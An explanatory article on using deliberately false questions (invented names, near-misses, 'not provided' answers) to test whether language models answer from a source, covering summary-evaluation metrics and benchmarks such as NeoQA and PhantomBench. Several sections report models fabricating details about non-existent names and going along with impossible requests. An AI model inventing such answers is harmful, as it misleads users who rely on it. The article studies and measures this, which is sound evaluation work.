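# Deliberately false questions as controls in evaluation with language models

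## Why true questions alone cannot separate reading from guessing

A deliberately false question asks about something that a given text does not support, such as a person who never appears in it or a date it does not contain. Researchers who evaluate language models mix these questions with ordinary ones as a control, to test whether a model takes its answers from the text. If the model answers "yes" to a question about a colonel the evaluator made up, it did not take that answer from the text. A question counts as false when the text does not support it, even if the statement inside it is true of the world.

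A short news item shows why evaluators need such a control. Soldiers from the United States, Albania, Croatia and Macedonia began a month-long joint exercise on a Tuesday, according to an announcement by the U.S. embassy the same day. Zhang, Zuo and Jing (2024), in *Fine-grained and Explainable Factuality Evaluation for Multimodal Summarization*, use this item as an example, and their questions about it include, in substance, these five:

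1. Did the exercise begin on Tuesday?
2. Are Croatian forces taking part?
3. Did the U.S. embassy make the announcement?
4. Will the exercise last a month?
5. Are U.S. soldiers exercising with Albanian soldiers?

The news item is the source, the text that should supply the answers. All five questions are true questions because the source supports a "yes" to each, so the answer key (the evaluator's list of correct answers) is "yes" five times. A one-line program that prints "yes" whatever it receives would score 100%. A careful reader would give the same five answers, so the results can't distinguish the two.

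A longer list of true questions helps rule out random guessing, but not a program that always prints "yes". Someone who flips a coin gets all five questions right about once in 32 attempts, and all ten on a longer list about once in a thousand. The program scores 100% however long the list is. Zhang and colleagues also ask whether the French military took part. The correct answer is "no", so adding this question to the original five lowers the program's score to five out of six.

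### Question-based evaluation

Questions like these come from a method for judging summaries. Older measures count the words that two texts share, so they miss errors of meaning. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives the example of a sentence about writing a paper in Vancouver and the same sentence with "not" added. The two sentences share nearly all their words but have opposite meanings.

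Their alternative has three steps. First, a question writer, which is a model or program, produces questions from the summary. Then an answerer, usually a second model, answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source article. Finally, a program compares the two answers to each question and averages the results. In their worked example, the article is a report on a rugby match. Asked who scored a first try of the season, the answerer gives Kevin Sinfield from the summary and Joel Moon from the article. Asked who was sent to Leeds Rhino for the first time, it gives Ryan Hall from the summary but finds no answer in the article, because there Hall went to the sin-bin. The answers agree only on the third question, about a number of matches, where both are six. The mismatches also show where the summary went wrong, which a count of shared words cannot do.

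Eyal, Baumel and Elhadad (2019), in *Question Answering as an Automatic Evaluation Metric for News Article Summarization*, trace the use of questions to evaluate summaries by hand back to 1998. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2017) automated the method in *A Semantic QA-Based Approach for Text Summarization Evaluation*. They treated a text as a small knowledge base, generated hundreds of questions or more from the original documents, and counted how many a summary could answer. Eyal and colleagues instead deleted names from a human-written summary and checked whether a program could restore them from the machine's summary. Later metrics differ mainly in which text the questions come from. SummaQA, also from 2019, took them from the source to test whether the summary covers it, while Wang and colleagues took them from the summary to test whether it contains anything made up. Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss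 and Roth (2020), in *Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality*, went back to human-written reference summaries, and Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, combined questions from the source with questions from the summary. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, examined the method's components and found that writing the questions and deciding whether the source answers them at all were especially critical. *LongSumEval* (2026) still applies the method, to summaries of long documents.

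Most of these metrics asked open questions. Chen and colleagues allowed only "who", "when" and "where" questions. A fixed answering habit doesn't help on such questions, because no habit would produce an answer like "Joel Moon". But the answers are hard to grade. Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" are the same answer but share no words, so a word-matching score treats them as a complete mismatch. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, chose yes/no questions to avoid this problem, since a program can compare two such answers without calling another model. With yes/no questions, however, a model that always gives the same answer can be right every time.

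Comparing answers from the source and the summary makes the problem worse, because an answerer that always says "yes" gives the same answer from both texts and makes every summary look perfectly consistent with its source. Adding false questions exposes this only if there is an answer key, since the answerer says "yes" to those from both texts too. Gilhuly and Shahzad found that their question writer, GPT-3.5-Turbo, tended to write only questions with the answer "yes", without being asked to. They changed the prompt to require an answer key and four questions (three for a very short summary), at least one with the answer "no". They then checked the answers given from the summary against the key. An answerer that always says "yes" can get at most three out of four right on this check.

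Zhang and colleagues have a variant of their method for cases without a human-written summary. The question writer produces only questions whose correct answer is "yes" according to the machine's summary, and the score is the share that also get a "yes" when answered from the source text or its accompanying image. An answerer that always said "yes" would therefore give full marks to a completely invented summary. The actual answerers in the study did better than that, but Zhang and colleagues could show this only because human annotators had answered the same questions.

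### Three ways to be right without the source

Survey researchers use the term acquiescence for people's tendency to say "yes" to whatever a question asserts. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists studies that found it in answers about politics and personality. Acquiescence is one form of response bias, a leaning toward one answer regardless of the question. Whether language models lean toward "yes" or "no" has to be measured.

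A model may also answer from what it learned in training. If its training text included the news item itself or other reports of the same exercise, it can answer all five questions from memory. It can do this even with the source in view, as an experiment in *Judging Against the Reference* shows. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave language models reference answers to grade by, but first replaced the correct answers with different ones, for example by swapping the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon's name for another person's. Many graders then rejected answers that matched the reference. This problem almost disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the grader's own answer, so the graders could evidently follow the instructions and were relying on memory. GPT-5, the newest model tested, made this error far less than most.

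An evaluator can tell the model to stick to the text, but the instruction alone does not show that the model follows it. Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments*, grade a text by the exam questions that it can answer, and they worded their prompt to keep the model to the text. Lee and colleagues also tried detailed instructions, but these did not solve the problem with their graders.

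The remaining way to answer correctly is to infer what is plausible, which requires neither the article nor any memory of it. An exercise that a U.S. embassy announces probably involves U.S. soldiers. Military exercises often last for weeks, and someone who asks about Croatian forces probably has a reason to. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that language-model judges score somewhat above chance at deciding whether a document supports a claim when they never see the document, though such a result cannot separate plausible inference from memory.

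False questions are good at exposing the first of these but much less dependable with the other two. An answerer that always says "yes" gets every false question wrong, whatever the topic. Whether a false question exposes memory depends on its content. Suppose French troops did stay away, and the model remembers this from other reports. It will then correctly reject the French question without having read the source. To detect memory, the evaluator has to ask about something that is true in the world but absent from the source, such as whether Tirana is the capital of Albania. Someone relying only on the news item has to reply that it does not give the answer, while a model that draws on memory says "yes".

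To detect plausible inference, evaluators need a false question that sounds as likely as the true ones. A question about Slovenian soldiers might work, but anyone could reject one about Martian infantry without reading the source. Evaluators use two main kinds of false question, which differ in how plausible they sound. The first uses an invented name for a person, place or thing, or at least a name that does not occur in the source. The second, the near-miss question, takes names and facts from the source and combines or alters them wrongly. Zhang and colleagues' examples include two near-misses, one about whether the exercise involves only the United States and Albania and another about whether it began on Wednesday. Neither contains an unfamiliar name that would let an answerer dismiss it.

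### A model under test and a model as measuring tool

The meaning of a wrong answer depends on the answerer's job. In some tests, the answerer is the model that will serve users, such as an assistant that answers customers from a company's policy documents. A "yes" to a false question is then the failure the evaluator was looking for, since the model would presumably mislead a customer in the same way.

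In some evaluations, the model answering the questions is part of the measuring tool. It reads and grades summaries or answers that another system wrote, and is often called a judge. If the judge answers "yes" to a false question, that is a measurement error, and without a control it goes unnoticed into a score that readers take as a fact about the other system's text. One of Gilhuly and Shahzad's summarizers, TextRank, copies two sentences out of the article, so its summaries can hardly contradict their source. They still scored well short of perfect consistency, which Gilhuly and Shahzad attributed to their evaluator. In their survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) write that the success of question-based evaluation depends on good questions and a high-performing answerer. False questions are one way to check the answerer.

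Evaluators also ask models false questions about invented people or places without supplying a source text. Using knowledge from training is then not cheating, because the model has nothing else to go on, and the right response is that it knows of no such person or place. The invented name must be absent from everything the model may have learned, whereas in a test with a source it only has to be absent from that text, which a word search can confirm.

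### Yes, no and not provided

This kind of test needs a third answer besides "yes" and "no". *Yes, No or IDK* (Sulem, Hay and Roth, 2022) gives the example of a sentence saying that Jane, a native of Los Angeles, married a lawyer from New York City. The sentence supports answering "no" to "Was Jane born in France?" A hasty reader may also answer "yes" to "Did she marry in New York?", but the sentence doesn't say where the wedding took place, so the correct answer is that one cannot tell. Sulem and colleagues call this answer "IDK", for "I don't know", and treat it as part of comprehension because they see noticing what a text leaves out as another sign of having understood it. Other researchers call it "unknown", "unanswerable" or "not enough information", and Zhang and colleagues use "not provided". FraCaS, a set of 346 inference problems from 1996, already included a "don't know" answer.

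Choosing "not provided" is a form of abstention, which means declining to give a specific answer because the information is missing. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, observed that reading programs tended to make unreliable guesses when the text did not contain the answer, and published over 50,000 unanswerable questions to train and test them on abstention. Scialom and colleagues made more such examples with little effort by pairing questions with the wrong paragraphs. Evaluators generally just instruct current language models to abstain. The *LongSumEval* prompt, for example, tells the model to return "UNANSWERABLE" if the summary lacks the information. When a model answers in its own words, evaluators still have to recognise which replies are abstentions. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) lists a dozen wordings that count, from "N/A"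 to "Answer not in context".

The third answer, "unknown", also makes the comparison of two texts more informative. Suppose the answer to a question based on the summary is "yes". If the answer based on the source is "no", the summary contradicts the source. If it is "unknown", the summary has added something, which Gilhuly and Shahzad count separately as hallucination. If the source answers the question and the summary does not, the summary has only left something out.

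When "not provided" is allowed as a third answer, a program can also print that every time. Such a program would fail all five questions about the military exercise, but it would get full marks on a test made up entirely of invented names, where "not provided" is always the correct answer.

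## The published recipe for false questions in summary evaluation

A program that always gives the same answer will fail a test that needs all three. Zhang and colleagues, whose news item supplied the questions about the military exercise, asked for such a mix of answers in a prompt they published in February 2024. Their paper appears to be the first to set out the whole recipe in one place: yes/no questions with "not provided" as a third permitted answer, some questions false on purpose, and roughly equal numbers of each answer. They named the method FALLACIOUS and built it to check summaries of texts that come with a picture. GPT-4, now several generations old, wrote the questions and answered them from the text, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but most of the flaws in the design would affect a newer model too.

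### The prompt and its output

Zhang and colleagues give GPT-4 a news article and ask it to write yes/no questions and answer them based on the article. The questions should cover as much of the content as possible, and a longer article with more names should get more questions. They also ask GPT-4 to "intentionally ask some incorrect questions to verify the accuracy of the answers", for example by bringing in names or places the article doesn't mention, and to record "no" as the answer to these. GPT-4 should also try to keep "yes", "no" and "not provided" answers in roughly equal proportion.

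The prompt contains one suggestion for writing a question whose answer is "no" and none for writing one whose answer is "not provided". It also assigns names that never occur in the article to "no" questions, although such names are the easiest material for "not provided" questions.

The paper includes the ten questions GPT-4 wrote about the military exercise. Five have the answer "yes". They cover the Tuesday start, the Croatian forces, the embassy's announcement, the month-long duration and the Macedonian soldiers. The other five have the answer "no". None has the answer "not provided", although the prompt specifies that about a third should.

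GPT-4's five "no" questions are of three kinds. Three questions are near-misses, which ask whether the exercise involves only the United States and Albania, whether it lasted a year, and whether it began on Wednesday. The article contradicts all three. Only the question about the French military follows the prompt's suggestion, and since the article never mentions France, the answer key's "no" is debatable. The last question is about the text itself. It asks whether the news summary gives any information about the purpose of the exercise, and "no" is correct because the text gives none. If GPT-4 had asked whether the purpose was to train for peacekeeping, the correct answer would have been "not provided".

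This is only one example, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often each answer occurred among the thousands of other questions in their study, so it's unclear whether the missing category is typical. But the prompt table uses this example to illustrate the method, and it shows that a model can fail to follow an explicit request for equal shares, so anyone who relies on the balance has to count the answers afterwards.

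### Two scoring formulas

The false questions belong to the variant of the method that Zhang and colleagues call reference-based. It requires a human-written reference summary. GPT-4 answers every question twice, once from the reference and once from the machine's summary, and the score is the share of questions that get the same answer both times:

$$S_r = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{I}\big(a_r(q) = a_s(q)\big)$$

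Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $|Q|$ is their number, $a_r(q)$ is the answer to question $q$ from the reference, and $a_s(q)$ is the answer from the machine's summary. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In the reference-free variant, whose questions are all meant to have the answer "yes", GPT-4 answers from the source text and BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, answers from the picture. A "yes" from either is enough:

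$$S_s = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbb{I}\big(a_t(q) = \text{yes}\ \text{ or }\ a_i(q) = \text{yes}\big)$$

with $a_t(q)$ for the answer from the text and $a_i(q)$ for the answer from the image.

The score accepts a "yes" from either model because a summary may correctly include something that only the picture shows. This also makes the score more vulnerable to a bias toward "yes", since a bias in either model is enough to distort it. Suppose a summary wrongly says that the exercise begins on Wednesday. GPT-4 reads the article and answers "no". BLIP-2 receives a photograph of soldiers, which can't show the day of the week, and if it guesses "yes", the error counts as a fact.

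Neither formula uses the answer key. This is odd, because the prompt describes the false questions as a check on the answers, and GPT-4 records an answer to each one. Without the key, an answerer that accepts the French troops from both texts even gains a point.

The paper is also inconsistent about which answers GPT-4 may give. The method description lists "yes", "no" and "not provided", but the only answering prompt in the paper allows only 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes". The sample question in that prompt comes from the reference-free variant, where a third answer would make no difference because only "yes" earns credit. Zhang and colleagues may therefore have used another prompt for the reference-based variant, but they don't print one. Anyone trying to reproduce the score has to guess which answers were allowed, and the guess affects the result.

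### How an empty summary earns points

Agreement between two texts is easy to reach on questions that neither can answer. For example, a set might have nine questions, three of each kind as the prompt asks, and the three with the key answer "no" might use names that occur in neither text. The machine's summary might be a sentence about the weather, while the reference contains all the facts in the true questions.

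| Three questions about | Answer from the reference | Answer from the weather sentence | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| facts in the reference | yes | not provided | 0 |
| names absent from both texts | no | no | 3 |
| details that neither text settles | not provided | not provided | 3 |

The weather sentence scores six out of nine, or 67%, whether the answerer replies "no" or "not provided" about the absent names, as long as it gives the same reply for both texts. A perfect summary scores 100%, so only the top third of the scale is left to distinguish a useless summary from a perfect one.

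Near-miss questions lower this floor if the answerer can choose among three answers. The answer to a near-miss is "no" when based on the reference, which contradicts it, and "not provided" when based on the weather sentence. The answers then match only on the three unsettled details, so the floor drops to three out of nine. With the printed choice of 0 or 1, the floor returns to six out of nine, because the answerer has to enter 0 for everything a text does not support.

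Short references make the problem worse. In the news data that Zhang and colleagues used, the source sentences average 22 words and the references 8, yet the questions come from the source. A reference for the military exercise might name only the four participating countries. It would then support a "yes" to only two of the ten printed questions, the ones about Croatian and Macedonian soldiers. If the answerer can reply only with 0 or 1, the weather sentence disagrees with this reference on those two questions and scores eight out of ten. A word-for-word copy of the source article, which cannot contain an error, disagrees with it on three (the Tuesday start, the embassy and the duration) and scores seven. With three permitted answers the gap widens, with the weather sentence scoring seven and the copy five.

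The false questions are not the only cause of this problem, but they supply five of the weather sentence's eight points, and some are more useful than others. The French question can lower a summary's score only if the summary mentions French troops, which a summarizer is very unlikely to invent, so in practice it adds a point to every summary. The Wednesday question is more useful because it can penalize an error more than an omission. If the reference gives the day and the answerer replies with 0 or 1, a summary that leaves out the day loses one point, on the Tuesday question, while a summary that gives the day as Wednesday loses two. Allowing the third answer, "not provided", removes this advantage, because a summary without the day then gets that answer on both questions and also loses two points.

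Other researchers have described ways to avoid the floor. Gilhuly and Shahzad remark that an evaluator could leave out questions that neither text can answer. In the nine-question example, this removes the three unsettled details. If the answerer replies "not provided" to the three absent names, it removes those too, and the weather sentence scores zero out of three. If the answerer replies "no", those questions stay in and the weather sentence still gets three out of six. *LongSumEval* has a separate score for coverage, which is the share of questions from the source that the summary can answer. Matching non-answers earn no credit in that score, so the weather sentence would get zero.

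### The comparison with human ratings

Zhang and colleagues tested both variants on 200 summaries from each of two collections. MMSS contains English news sentences, each with a picture and a headline, and CEPSUM contains Chinese product descriptions. For the reference-based variant, GPT-4 wrote 4 to 12 questions for each news item and 5 to 15 for each product, for totals of 1,668 and 2,040. The reference-free variant used three questions for each news summary and six for each product summary. Annotators answered all the questions from the text and from the image, and rated each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5.

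By this standard, GPT-4 answered correctly from the text 95.3% of the time, and BLIP-2 answered correctly from the image 82.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text answerer is reliable, which seems fair for the questions as a whole. But they don't report accuracy on false questions separately, and it could be much lower. If one question in ten used an absent name, as in the printed example, GPT-4 could have accepted nearly half of those names and still scored 95.3% overall.

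They computed the Pearson correlation between the scores and the human ratings, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. Their baselines included BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning, and CLIPBERTScore, which adds a measure of how well the summary fits the picture.

| Metric | News (MMSS) | Products (CEPSUM) |
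|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| CLIPBERTScore | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Reference-based, with false questions | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Reference-free, text only | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Reference-free, text and picture | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The variant with false questions beats both baselines, more convincingly on the product data than on the news data. On the news data, it leads BERTScore by only 0.03. With 200 summaries, a correlation of 0.48 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.37 to 0.58, so that lead is weak evidence of an improvement.

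These results don't show what the false questions in particular contribute, because Zhang and colleagues did not also run the reference-based variant without them. Their ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes, separate the text from the picture but leave the questions unchanged. The closest comparison is with the reference-free variant, which has no false questions and correlates with the human ratings at least as well in every row of the table. With ChatGPT in place of GPT-4, the two variants scored almost the same on the news data, at 0.48 without false questions and 0.47 with them.

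Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the references. They suggest that people replace and rephrase a document's words when they summarize it, which makes questions about the document harder to answer from the summary. This is plausible, but the way they collected the ratings offers a simpler explanation. The annotators judged the machine's summary against the source text and the picture. The reference-free variant makes the same comparison, while the reference-based variant compares the summary with a headline of about eight words and lowers its score for including true details that the headline lacks. The result shows that a metric of this kind can match human ratings without false questions, but the variants differ in too many ways for it to show that false questions do any harm.

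The floor could also be present in these data without showing up in the table. Adding the same amount to every score leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged, and so does rescaling all scores to fit the top third of the scale. The floor would reduce the correlation only if it differed between items, which is likely because the number of questions varied threefold and some references leave out more than others. However, a reader who sees a single score of 0.7 cannot tell whether the summary is decent or empty.

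### Four questions with at least one "no"

Gilhuly and Shahzad use a simpler version of the recipe. They require at least one of four questions to have the answer "no", but they set no target for the other answers. They also don't suggest using absent names, so any question with the answer "no" meets the requirement.

They describe several details that the earlier paper leaves out. The model answers each question directly after writing it. By the fourth question, its three earlier answers are part of its input, so it can make the last answer "no" if none of the others is. Their prompt shows the desired format with blank placeholders, because GPT-3.5-Turbo often copied real example questions into its output even when the summary was about something else. They allow "Unknown" as an answer because some summaries were too short for four questions, and the model would then write a fourth one anyway,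 followed by a long explanation of why nobody could answer it. With "Unknown" allowed, it could give a short answer instead. According to the prompt, the summary should ideally answer every question, so "Unknown" is meant only for exceptions, whereas Zhang and colleagues wanted it to be the answer to a third of the test questions.

Gilhuly and Shahzad call a pair of "unknown" answers only weakly consistent, but they give it full credit. Even so, the floor affects their score less because the questions come from the summary, which usually contains the answers.

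Gilhuly and Shahzad's more important advance is to check the answers against the key. Each summary gets what they call a meta evaluation score, the share of answers that match. The false questions in the earlier prompt seemed to be for this check, which needs no annotators. They ran it on seven summarizers' summaries of 6,370 BBC articles, each between 100 and 400 words long. The share was between 0.83 and 0.87, and the summarizers' consistency scores were between 0.79 and 0.83. The tool's answers therefore fail to match the key 13 to 17 percent of the time, while only about four points separate the best summarizer from the worst. Gilhuly and Shahzad take this as a reason not to rank the summarizers definitively, which seems right. The human-written summaries in the collection scored only 0.62, a gap large enough to trust despite the tool's errors. The low score makes sense because the people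 who wrote those summaries often added facts that the articles lack.

The score of 0.83 is not far above the 0.75 that an answerer could reach by always saying "yes". Gilhuly and Shahzad don't report how many questions had each answer, and equal numbers would have made the score easier to interpret. However, they set the check to zero for a whole summary if an answer is missing or the key has the wrong format, so part of the shortfall may not reflect reading errors.

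Gilhuly and Shahzad also tried a second method, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo lists the facts in a summary and then judges each one true or false. When applied to the summary the facts came from, this method agreed with itself 87% to 93% of the time, and they conclude that it is more reliable than asking questions. The comparison is unfair because every fact on the list comes from the summary, so the correct verdict is always "true", and a judge that printed "true" without reading anything would score 100%. With the questions, by contrast, the correct answer is not always "yes". Adding a few altered facts to the list, such as the wrong day of the week, would have made the comparison fairer.

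### Later metrics

The recipe does not seem to be widely used by people who build metrics for summaries. *Bridging Multimodal and Video Summarization* (Haopeng Zhang, 2025) surveys the field and lists FALLACIOUS as a metric that works with or without a reference, but does not mention the false questions. *LongSumEval* measures coverage with salient questions from the source and consistency with question-answer pairs from the summary, and neither score requires false questions. For consistency, it counts an answer only if it is similar enough to the answer from the source.

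The clearest case is *FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2025), a metric for video descriptions from Liqiang Jing, who had worked on FALLACIOUS. *FIFA* keeps the reference-free half of the earlier design. A language model breaks a description of a video into small facts and turns each into a yes/no question. A second model answers the questions from the video, and only "yes" earns credit. *FIFA* adds a map of which questions depend on which. If the answer to whether there is a dog is "no", the question of whether the dog is white earns nothing, whatever its answer. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the answering model may hallucinate. They defend its use because short yes/no answers tend to contain few hallucinations, and they check this stage separately with its own evaluation set.

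Jing and colleagues also found a way to catch wrongly combined facts without writing any false questions. In their example, a video shows one person in red clothes and another in a blue hat, but the description gives both to the same person. Separate questions about whether there are red clothes, whether there is a blue hat and whether a person is wearing each all get a correct "yes". They therefore add a question that joins the details, and its correct answer is "no". It works like a near-miss question, except that the mistake comes from the model under test and not from the question writer. A correct description produces no questions whose correct answer is "no", so an answerer that always says "yes" would get every question about it right, but would also wrongly pass the description with the misplaced hat.

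## How invented names are made and checked

A model may be able to answer the question about the French military from memory, because France exists. Nothing in the training data describes an army that the evaluator invented, so a model that reports how many soldiers that army sent has made up the number.

Invented names also make grading easy, because any specific answer is wrong and the evaluator doesn't need a reference answer. In a test with a source, this holds as long as the source doesn't contain the name. Without a source, the evaluator may record a correct answer as a fabrication if the name turns out to be real, so the most thorough checks come from these tests.

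### Where the names come from

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, made an early set of invented names with an online fantasy name generator. They put these names for animals, foods, medicines, sports and countries into templates to make 2,078 questions, and wrote 2,072 more with real names. They also took 3,000 ordinary questions from an existing collection and replaced a random noun in each with an invented one. A third part of their benchmark, UnknownBench, asks about real things in false relations. Across all three parts, GPT-4 refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. These figures are three years old, but pairing invented names with real ones is still good practice, because the refusal rate on answerable questions is needed to distinguish a model that recognises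 invented names from one that refuses a lot.

A language model can also supply the names. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked language models to invent businesses, events and products. One of their questions is about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A name like this sounds natural, so a real bookstore may already have it. For animals, plants and medicines, Bang and colleagues recombined parts of real names, as in the animal *Penapis lusitanica*. These fields have reference lists, so a program can look up the new names.

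Invented names are especially easy to check in software, because public registries list the packages that programmers install. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote requests for packages that no registry contained. One was `serde_ultra`, which resembles `serde`, a real package for the programming language Rust. Any program that imports `serde_ultra` relies on a package that doesn't exist, however well the rest of the code is written.

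Another method needs no search. Roig (2026), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, describes RIKER, a benchmark in which a program fills a database with people, companies and properties, then generates leases, field reports and staff evaluations from it. The program draws the names from a large pool and leaves some unused. The only correct answer to a question about a landlord with an unused name is "unknown". Because the name looks just like those in the leases, a model can't tell from its style that it is missing from them.

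Names from fiction, such as Cyberdyne Systems or Narnia, are easy to find but less useful than invented names, because the training data contains plenty about them and a model can give a specific answer without making anything up. They are suited to testing whether a model answers from memory when the source doesn't contain the answer, much like the question about Tirana. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026), which studies how training changes which things a model treats as real, keeps names from fiction separate from made-up ones such as Orrenhaus Labs.

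### Inventing the whole source

An evaluator can also make up everything in the source, including the events. Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *NEOQA* because tests built on real news go out of date. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes without any articles, it did better on the older quizzes, whose answers were probably in its training data.

For NeoQA, GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, then news articles and questions about them. Glockner and colleagues checked every name against Wikipedia to exclude well-known real ones. Because GPT-4o could still have retold a real scandal under new names, they had it propose several mutually exclusive continuations after each event and picked one at random. In one timeline, a company called Amber Glaze Delights faces accusations about where it buys its ingredients. In one proposed continuation, the company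 suspended operations for an internal audit, but a different one was picked.

In the same timeline, a blogger named Selvia Renek publishes an investigation that spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal, and later questions whether a new certification program is robust enough. One answerable question is what the author of the piece with that hashtag questioned about the program. Answering it requires knowing both who wrote the piece and what that person later said. GPT-4o also turned such questions into near-misses, such as what the author questioned about the program's cost.

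The models chose among seven options, including that the question was unanswerable. With all the articles available, Qwen2.5 32B got 79.4% of the two-fact questions right. It did much worse on near-misses, rejecting 38.6% of those that contradicted the articles and 26.7% of those that added an unverifiable detail. GPT-4 Turbo scored 88% on two-fact questions in a smaller sample and 15% on each kind of near-miss. Both models are now old. When Glockner and colleagues removed the article that identified Renek as the author, or its equivalent in other timelines, the models often still gave the original answer. They evidently matched the question to the most similar fact without checking that the fact was about the right person.

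A model can sometimes guess the right answers about an invented source without reading it. Given four options and no articles, GPT-4 Turbo answered 53.6% of the two-fact questions correctly, about twice the rate of chance. On questions about the number of days between two events, it scored 24.4%, close to the 25% expected by chance. Glockner and colleagues found no obvious clues in the questions it got right. They suspect that a language model can easily predict text from a similar model.

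### PhantomBench

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the largest effort to make and check such names, with 62,411 names and no source text. About 37,000 are technical terms from medicine, science and law, and the rest are mainly names of events, such as festivals, elections and accidents.

To make a term, a program cuts two real words at common prefixes or suffixes and joins the pieces. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". It then replaces half the words of a real term, so that "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry". The replacement can also be an ordinary word from another term, as in "levamisole dermatitis". For events, the program uses frequent word sequences as patterns and rarer ones as content. It combines the pattern "Methods in" with "Intelligent Human" to name a conference "Methods in Intelligent Human".

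Jung and Gonen count a name as non-existent if it has no exact match in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They searched for each name with four different capitalizations and removed 31,001 of 109,573 candidates because they appeared at least once. Of those removed, 5,549 appeared more than a thousand times, so recombination often reproduces well-known names. To avoid repetition, they then limited how often each event pattern could appear, leaving 62,411 names.

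The filter misses some existing names. Dolma ends in 2023, so it lacks newer names, and an exact search for "constantflow element" won't find "constant flow element". Jung and Gonen ran two further checks on a sample of 2,260 names. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web and flagged 104 names, or 4.6%, as existing. In the other, the same model wrote variants with the same meaning, and for 156 names, or 6.9%, at least one variant occurred in Dolma. The 6.9% is an upper limit because some variants mean something else. When Jung and Gonen left out the flagged names, no result changed by more than 1.7 percentage points. Existing names could affect the results of a smaller test more. If an evaluator makes 20 names this way, about one will probably exist.

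### How the wording changes the result

Jung and Gonen asked six open models four questions about every name: whether it exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each reply as an abstention or not. In a check on 120 replies, its labels agreed with human annotators' labels at least as often as any single annotator's did. The fabrication rate is the share of replies that were not abstentions. It averaged 16.2% for questions about existence, about 22% for "when", about 29% for "where", and 33.4% for meaning.

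Fabrication rates differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives the rates in percent for four models on smaller subsets, first for terms and then for events and other names. The two Gemini models are the newest in the study.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 / 7.4 | 26.4 / 7.9 | 0.9 / 1.3 | 3.6 / 3.7 |
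| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 / 47.5 | 87.3 / 86.0 | 69.3 / 77.3 | 85.3 / 85.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 / 8.7 | 37.0 / 18.9 | 7.0 / 10.8 | 19.2 / 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 / 9.0 | 41.6 / 30.8 | 14.1 / 14.3 | 27.1 / 27.7 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely accepts invented terms when asked whether they exist, but it explains about two in five when asked what they mean. It does worse than the earlier Gemini 3.5 Flash in every column except the first, where the two models score nearly the same.

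Jung and Gonen attribute the gap to the assumptions in a question. A question about a festival's date assumes that the festival took place, and models tend to go along with the assumption. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B made up dates far less often than it accepted names as real. Jung and Gonen add that a question about meaning leaves more room for a plausible answer than one about a date or place. For terms, there may be a simpler reason. Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is an inflammation of the skin, so anyone who knows both words can work out what "levamisole dermatitis" would mean. The judge counts such a definition as a fabrication if the model presents the term as established, but this is a milder error than making up a date.

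Software requests show a similar effect. Dasu and colleagues found that 17 models went along with 64% of impossible requests phrased as examples for internal documentation, but 44% of those phrased as a quick question. Each request had only one phrasing, so these percentages compare different requests, and the uncertainty is large. Still, both studies suggest that models object less when a request sounds routine or settled.

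Wording also matters for yes/no questions about a source. "Does the article mention a Colonel Varn?" leaves his existence open, while "Did Colonel Varn command the exercise?" assumes it. If the results carry over to tests with a source, the second wording is the harder test, and fabrication rates from tests with different wordings aren't comparable.

Larger models don't reliably fabricate less. In the Qwen 3 family, fabrication generally fell as models grew to 14 billion parameters and then rose at 32 billion. Dasu and colleagues found that size helped much more with tasks that break a mathematical or logical limit than with requests involving packages and features that don't exist. From the smallest models to the largest, the share of bad answers fell from 84% to 32% on the first kind and from 88% to 61% on the second. A model can work out that two requirements contradict each other, but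 it can't work out by reasoning alone whether someone has published a package called `serde_ultra`.

### Rare names and cautious models

Few users will ask about levamisole dermatitis, so these rates matter mainly if they predict how a model treats real names. Jung and Gonen therefore asked the same questions about rare real names, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which occur at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, wording and type of name, abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare names and 0.306 with those for common names. So a model that often makes things up about invented names probably does the same with rare diseases or obscure legal terms.

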